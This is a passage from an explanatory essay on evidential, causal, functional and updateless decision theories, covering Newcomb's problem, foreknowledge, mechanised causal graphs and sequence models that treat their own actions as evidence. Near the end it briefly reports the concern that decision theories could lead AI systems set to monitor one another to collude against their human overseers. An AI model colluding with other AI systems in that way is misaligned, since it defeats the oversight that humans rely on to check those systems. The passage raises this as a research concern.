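Her smoking would be one explanation of the low birthweight, so it would make the genetic explanation less likely. Conditional expected utility therefore favours smoking if she cares enough about the baby's health, even though smoking cannot change the baby's genes. CDT recommends abstaining. Averaging over causal hypotheses does not help, because the correlation exists within a single hypothesis.

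Hitchcock had already extended Meek and Glymour's analysis to exotic decisions, such as ones with crystal balls and time travellers. He supposes that the agent intervenes and then conditions on the foreknown fact. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, shows where this method succeeds. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and that an oracle tells a smoker their lungs will blacken. Conditioning on black lungs blocks the only path from the intervention to cancer, so the smoker may as well enjoy smoking. But in the birthweight problem the foreknown fact is a collider, so conditioning on it opens a path.

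Stern proposes that the agent update on an intervention that produces the foreknown fact, not on the fact itself. The pregnant woman would reason as if something outside the graph had made her baby underweight, regardless of her actions or the baby's genes. The probability of the genetic condition then stays at 5% whether she smokes or not, and she should abstain.

But the oracle told her only that the baby would be underweight, not that the cause would have nothing to do with her choice. Bayesians normally hold that people should condition on exactly what they have learned, and Stern admits that departing from this could start a new argument against CDT.

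His defence is that a genuine choice must be evidentially as well as causally autonomous. The other factors in the graph must not cause the agent's choice, and while deliberating the agent must not treat that choice as evidence about anything already settled. Stern finds a similar idea in the philosopher Frank Ramsey's work from 1929. The woman may believe that her smoking could turn out to be the reason for the low birthweight, but she should set that possibility aside when she decides.

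The method is more natural in some cases without an oracle. Suppose a doctor finds that a patient's lungs are already black, and the patient consults a published causal model whose only lung variable describes the lungs after the choice. The patient can infer that their lungs will be black and knows that the present choice is not the reason, so updating on an intervention describes the evidence correctly.

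### Two conditions on the chances of choices

In "The Chances of Choices", Stern returns to Meek and Glymour's original rule and considers what would have to be true of choices for it to give the advice that CDT gives. He discusses two conditions that a choice might have to meet in order to be genuine:

- **Chance Transparency:** the agent is certain of the chance that they will choose each option.
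- **Chance Indifference:** every option has the same chance, so each of two options has a chance of 0.5.

Chance Transparency answers the objection about uncertain chances. If the agent is certain of Ch(x), then Ch(x) is the same on every hypothesis and has zero covariance with anything else, so choosing x is no evidence about which hypothesis is true. Schwarz's example violates the condition because the chance of intervening is 0.9 on one hypothesis and 0.1 on the other. An agent who believes that their choice satisfies Chance Indifference also satisfies Chance Transparency, so either condition is enough.

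Chance Transparency does not help with foreknowledge. Suppose the pregnant woman is certain that she has a 50% chance of smoking. With the invented numbers above, learning that the baby will be underweight raises that chance to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.0975), or about 71%. She is just as certain of the new figure, so the condition still holds, but smoking is still correlated with the baby's genes.

Chance Indifference does rule this case out, since 71% is not 50%. Stern uses this to support his treatment of foreknowledge. If unequal chances make a choice less than genuine, evidence that shifts the chances can do so too. Defenders of the condition therefore have a reason to require evidential autonomy, and so to update on an intervention that produces the foreknown fact.

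Both conditions are hard to believe. Chance Transparency requires people to know the exact chances of their own choices. Stern suggests that it might be supported by the view, held by some philosophers, that people know their own intentions without observing themselves, but knowing what one intends is much less than knowing a precise chance. Chance Indifference is even harder to believe. People's upbringing, genes and personality incline them towards some options, and a lifelong smoker deciding whether to light another cigarette probably does not have a 50% chance of declining. If the condition is right, few everyday decisions are genuine choices.

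Stern does not claim that Chance Indifference is true. He says that if it is false, this may be the start of an argument against CDT's recommendations from within the interventionist approach. That seems fair, since the main reason to accept such a strong condition is that it rescues those recommendations.

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that foreknowledge poses no new problems for CDT. He thinks some of the supposed problems are not problems, some are old problems in a new form, and some belong to theories of what would happen if one acted differently. He also challenges Stern's updating method with cases in which the agent is certain that their current choice will bring about the foreknown fact. In these cases, the method has the agent reason as if something else had produced the fact, even though the agent knows that nothing else did.

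Stern replies that these agents can be sure they are not making a genuine choice, so the standards of rational choice do not apply to them and, on his approach, it does not matter what they do. His reply is consistent, but it resembles one he rejected in his dissertation when discussing perfect predictors. He used a test from Dummett there, by which an agent with foreknowledge can still have something to decide because they may not yet know what they will do.

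### Is P(y|do(x)) a conditional probability?

Meek and Glymour might seem to have a simpler answer to the objection about uncertain chances. Their intervention variable has a value for "no intervention", and according to Stern, they treat this as its actual value and the others as hypothetical. "No intervention" then has probability 1, and each intervention has probability 0, under every causal hypothesis. Since these chances do not vary, they cannot be correlated with anything.

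Stern points out that this defeats the purpose of the argument. The standard definition of conditional probability is P(y|x) = P(x and y) / P(x), which is undefined if P(x) is 0. An agent who uses Pearl's P(y|do(x)) in this way asks what would be likely if they performed a hypothetical act, not what is likely given their actual act. That is a question for CDT, and evidential decision theorists have no reason to accept a rule based on it.

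Huber's case for counting probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities even so includes this formula:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_c P(y|x,c) P(c)

where c ranges over the possible values of the direct causes of X. In the smoking-gene example, the only direct cause of smoking is the gene, and the formula gives the same 14% risk of cancer as dropping the factor for smoking.

On Huber's interpretation, people who act learn both that the act has occurred and that someone has made it occur while the background conditions stayed the same. Rational people should condition on their total evidence, so they should condition on both facts. At least one version of CDT then becomes a kind of EDT for agents who take all their evidence into account. In *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, Huber reaches the same conclusion by giving positive probability to worlds in which an intervention has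 overridden the model's equations. This avoids dividing by zero, so his result is compatible with Stern's point.

However, it does not independently support Meek and Glymour's premise. Ordinary conditioning on smoking would use the same formula with P(c|x) in place of P(c), which gives the gene a weight of 50% instead of 20%. Conditioning and intervening differ only in those weights, and using P(c) already assumes that the intervention is no evidence about the gene. An agent who suspects that the gene influenced their decision has no reason to accept that assumption.

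## Intervening on the act or on the algorithm in agent foundations

Agent foundations is research on the basic theory of rational agents, including computer programs. Newcomb's problem is less far-fetched for a program than for a person. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that others can copy or inspect an AI system's source code or model weights.

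If a predictor runs the agent's own code, the act has a known cause inside the graph:

prediction ← code → act

A person facing Newcomb's problem might wonder whether their intention comes from outside the causal graph. A program deliberates by running its code, so its choice is not an intervention on the act in Meek and Glymour's sense. Researchers in agent foundations have therefore asked which variable, other than the act, an agent should treat itself as setting.

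Most agent foundations writers who use the idea of intervention took it from Pearl. MacDermott and colleagues do not cite Meek and Glymour, and neither does Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who had worked out a similar theory in the 1970s, does cite them in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012).

### Three variables an agent could set

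*Decision theory*, a LessWrong post from 2009, argues that Pearl's method explains how to calculate what would happen if a variable had a different value, but not which variable represents an agent's options. It describes three candidates:

- the act itself
- the agent's "innards", meaning the physical circuitry between its inputs and its outputs
- the output of the abstract computation that the agent carries out

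In Newcomb's problem, an agent that intervenes on its act two-boxes, because the act does not affect the prediction. An agent that intervenes on its internal workings one-boxes if the predictor scanned them, because different workings would have led to a different prediction. An agent that intervenes on the output of its algorithm also one-boxes, because the predictor computed that same output.

The second and third candidates give different results when two agents run the same algorithm but have no causal contact. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

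Changing the act or the circuitry in one room has no effect on the other room, so an agent who sets either one gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever her twin does. If she sets the output of the algorithm, both choices change together, so she is choosing between $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting, and she cooperates.

A commenter on the post points out that all three approaches treat the variable the agent sets as uncorrelated with everything except its effects. This is Meek and Glymour's premise about interventions, and each approach applies it to a different variable.

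### Timeless and functional decision theory

In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky develops the third option into a theory. He adds nodes to the causal graph for the results of abstract computations and treats the agent's decision as one of these results.

Yudkowsky begins his case for treating Newcomb's problem differently from the smoking gene with commitments made in advance. (His version of the gene problem uses chewing gum, because smoking really does cause cancer.) A causal decision theorist who can bind themselves to one-box before the predictor examines them should do so, because this causes the predictor to put the million in the box. But they have no reason to bind themselves to abstain from smoking, since that would not change their genes. The two problems must therefore differ in structure, even though the act affects neither the million nor the gene.

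This argument shows that a disposition to one-box can cause the million to be there, but not that an agent who made no commitment should act as if they had. To reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares add their own premise that if it is rational to commit to something, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had committed to it. They report that some causal decision theorists reject this premise and accept that the best plan and the best later act can differ.

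Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's successor to the timeless theory. Leaving out what the agent has observed, they compare the three theories by the quantity that each maximises, where V is the value of the outcome and F is the output of the agent's decision function:

- EDT: E(V | act = a)
- CDT: E(V | do(act = a))
- FDT: E(V | do(F = a))

The table applies them to Newcomb's problem with a 95% accurate predictor and to the earlier smoking-gene example. As before, p is the prior probability that the opaque box is full.

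| | One box | Two boxes | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | $950,000 | $51,000 | −26.5 | about −7.6 |
| Intervene on the act | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | −13 | −14 |
| Intervene on the algorithm | $950,000 | $51,000 | −13 | −14 |

Intervening on the algorithm recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, as conditioning does, and smoking in the smoking problem, as intervening on the act does. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference by comparing the agent and the predictor to two calculators working out the same sum. If the sum had a different answer, both would display it. The predictor contains a model of the agent's decision function, so changing the function's output changes the prediction, but it does not change the gene, which computes nothing about the agent's choice.

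The gene might still influence which decision function the agent has. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in their version, where a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and usually gives them cancer. People with the lesion run one function and people without it run another, and the agent cannot tell which one they run. If p is now the probability that the agent has the lesion, setting the output of the first function to "smoke" adds p × $1,000 to the expected value without changing p, so smoking is still better.

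Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think the smoking problem is "badly confused" and that philosophers should abandon it. It requires agents who do not know their own desires. Also, if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation for EDT to respond to.

They prefer a case they call XOR blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, then sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The letter explains that the predictor sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay.

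Once she has the letter, paying proves that she has no termites. An EDT agent therefore compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. Intervening on either the act or the algorithm does not change the probability of termites, so CDT and FDT agents refuse. Noticing her own inclinations does not help the EDT agent, because she would pay even with perfect self-knowledge.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have a case against intervening on the act. Death can perfectly predict whether an agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting in that city. The agent is in Damascus, survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Someone offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1, which Death cannot predict. If she lets the coin decide where she goes, she has a 50% chance of survival. Otherwise she will certainly die.

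A CDT agent turns down the coin. She treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so her calculation gives at least one city a survival chance of 50% or more. The better of two options is at least as good as a coin flip between them, so the coin does not seem worth $1 to her. She knows that Death will find her wherever she decides to go, but her calculation does not use that knowledge. Stern's argument about perfect predictors applies here, since no one can intervene on a choice that Death predicts perfectly, and a theory that assumes otherwise gives bad advice.

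FDT's recommendation depends on how a prediction is made, not just on how accurate it is. A comment on the 2009 post describes a predictor who looks only at a coloured dot on the agent's forehead. A red dot has always gone with a mental malfunction that makes people say "one box", and a blue dot with a working brain. This predictor does not model the agent's reasoning, so changing the algorithm's output would not change the prediction, and FDT recommends two-boxing. Many human predictors probably fall somewhere between reading a dot and running the agent's code, and it is less clear how to draw the graph for them.

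### What it means to change a mathematical fact

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's function outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. FDT needs an account of what else would be true if the function's output were different, and there is no agreed one.

Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, raises several difficulties in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In ordinary mathematical reasoning, anything follows from a false mathematical statement. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing implies that the opaque box is empty, but also that it holds a million dollars and that it holds a round square. Blocking these inferences would leave the agent certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while giving positive probability to something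 they rule out, which violates the laws of probability.

It is also unclear whether FDT's answers to other problems should change when we suppose that it gives a different answer in one. If they do, Schwarz points out, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

Even if the supposition makes sense, it can produce strange advice. In one of Schwarz's examples, an agent is sure that having children would make them miserable, and has reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the agent would probably not exist, and they would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, although the agent already exists whatever they decide.

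Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the missing account is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the algorithm's output changed, and people seem able to answer these. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent also imagines doing things it cannot do.

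These replies show that people have some informal grasp of such suppositions, but they do not provide the missing rules. A mathematician with an unproved conjecture does not yet know whether it is false, whereas FDT has to specify what would follow from an output even when the agent can work out that the function does not give it. The comparison with CDT is also incomplete, because investigators can often learn the effects of physical changes by experiment. Three years later, Levinstein and Soares still listed the need for such an account as the theory's most important new problem in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

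Schwarz asks why the agent could not suppose something less drastic, such as being the kind of agent who one-boxes, which is false of some agents but not impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, that the agent imagine running a different function. They reply that the agent would also have to imagine everyone who predicts its actual function making a different prediction, which brings back the original problem. This reply seems stronger for distant twins than for ordinary predictors. A predictor who examined a different kind of agent would naturally make a different prediction, and no mathematical fact would have to change.

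### Spohn's argument that causal decision theorists should one-box

Spohn argues for one-boxing by adding a node for the agent's decision to the graph, without including mathematical facts. By "decision" he means the whole state of belief and desire that ends in an intention to act.

His clearest example is the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the reward depends only on what it finds. By noon there will be no reason to drink, so it seems that nobody who foresees this can honestly form the intention. Spohn's graph is

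reward ← scan ← decision → drinking

A decision made before midnight causes both the scan result and the drinking. The person should therefore decide to drink, because $10,000 is worth more to them than avoiding a few hours of sickness. At noon they carry out the decision.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way, with the decision as a common cause of the prediction and the act. If one removes the decision from the graph, one has to add an arrow from the act to the prediction. This arrow represents the dependence that the common cause produces, even though it looks like backward causation.

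Spohn thinks a correlation with an act matters only when the decision is the common cause, so he regards his view as a form of CDT. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he agrees with CDT that the agent should smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, he thinks it would be rational neither to have the desire nor to smoke.

In a footnote, Spohn describes the account of CDT that he developed in German in 1976 as neglected and "very close to Meek and Glymour (1994)". He was then a committed two-boxer. Both accounts use ordinary conditional probabilities, and in both, an act that counts as an intervention is independent of everything it does not cause. Spohn still accepts this independence principle, but now applies it to a graph that includes the decision.

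Spohn admits that his treatment of Newcomb's problem has a weak point. The agent seems to start deliberating only in front of the boxes, which is too late for the decision to cause the prediction. He suggests that a rational agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and may discover this by deliberating. This is hard to believe of most people but more plausible for a program, because the code that determines its choice already exists when the predictor reads it.

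### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues provide a general way to represent such prior commitments. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, called its mechanism, that determines how it responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is a decision rule, which specifies what the agent will do for each thing it might observe. In Newcomb's problem, the way the predictor makes its prediction depends on this rule:

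act ← decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction

Evidential decision theory conditions on the act, which is evidence about the agent's decision rule and so about the prediction. Causal decision theory sets the act and removes the arrow from the rule to the act, while functional decision theory sets the rule.

The difference between a rule and an act matters most when the agent observes something before choosing. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, the first of which holds $1,000. A 99% accurate predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. An agent who sees the million can take $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, so EDT and CDT each recommend taking both boxes. But an agent who follows this rule will rarely see the million, and will average only $11,000. An agent who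 would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million, and take it otherwise, will average $990,010.

To recommend one-boxing here, a theory must evaluate whole rules, and must do so without conditioning on what the agent sees. MacDermott and colleagues call such theories "updateless". They classify theories by whether they are updateless and by whether they condition, intervene in a physical causal graph, or intervene in a "logical" one that treats copies of an algorithm as changing together. This gives six theories:

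| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem using only physical causation, but it differs from FDT in the twin case. In a physical graph, the shared source code causes both twins' rules, so setting one rule leaves the other unchanged. In a logical graph, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the twin's. The objection to changing mathematical facts is therefore a stronger objection to FDT's advice about twins than to its advice about predictors.

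Cooperation between twins can be undesirable. MacDermott and colleagues note that several AI safety proposals use AI systems to police one another, and that some decision theories could lead those systems to collude against their human overseers.

The theories also differ in how an agent could learn the probabilities it needs. For EDT, the agent need only watch similar agents face the same problem. CDT requires a randomised experiment that assigns acts to agents in a way the predictor cannot foresee. Updateless CDT requires a similar experiment that assigns decision rules. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody knows, even in principle, how to find the probabilities that FDT requires. They suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute, since it requires only observation and seems to disagree with FDT only in problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking problem.

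If nothing else in the graph causes the decision rule, conditioning on the rule and intervening on it give the same probabilities. Evidential and causal decision theorists could then share a method of calculation, as Meek and Glymour proposed, but would apply it to rules instead of acts. In the physical graph for the twin case, the shared source code causes the rule, so conditioning and intervening still give different probabilities.

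Decision rules also provide a test of whether a problem is well defined. Suppose the predictor in the transparent version forecasts whether the agent will one-box and fills the box accordingly. An agent could then make every forecast wrong by following the rule "one-box if and only if the million is missing", which contradicts the assumption that the predictor is accurate. In the graph, the act would depend on the prediction and the prediction on the act, forming a cycle. MacDermott and colleagues propose that an accurate prediction should always depend on the agent's rule and not on the act. The problem passes this test if the predictor instead forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, because a rule can determine that before the agent sees anything.

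### Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

The difference between conditioning and intervening has also caused practical problems in machine learning. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind studied sequence models, such as language models, which learn to predict what comes next in a sequence. When such a model acts, its past actions become part of the sequence it predicts from, and it can wrongly treat them as evidence about hidden facts.

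Suppose a model learns from recordings of an expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that box. In the recordings, opening the left box is perfect evidence that the prize is on the left. The model does not know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it picks the left box and then conditions on that action, it will become certain that the prize is there. Ortega and colleagues call such mistakes "auto-suggestive delusions".

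If θ is the hidden fact, a is the action and o is what the model observes afterwards, the two ways of updating are

P(θ|a,o) ∝ P(θ) P(a|θ) P(o|a,θ)

P(θ|do(a),o) ∝ P(θ) P(o|a,θ)

The first includes the factor P(a|θ), which describes how the expert's knowledge influenced the expert's actions. The second omits this factor, so the model learns about the prize only from what it finds in the box. Ortega and colleagues recommend the second for a model's own actions and show how to train models to use it. In this case, Meek and Glymour's distinction clearly supports that recommendation, because the location of the prize caused the expert's action but not the model's.

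Developers now routinely train models by reinforcement learning on the models' own actions. No expert's hidden knowledge influences those actions, so this particular false correlation does not arise.
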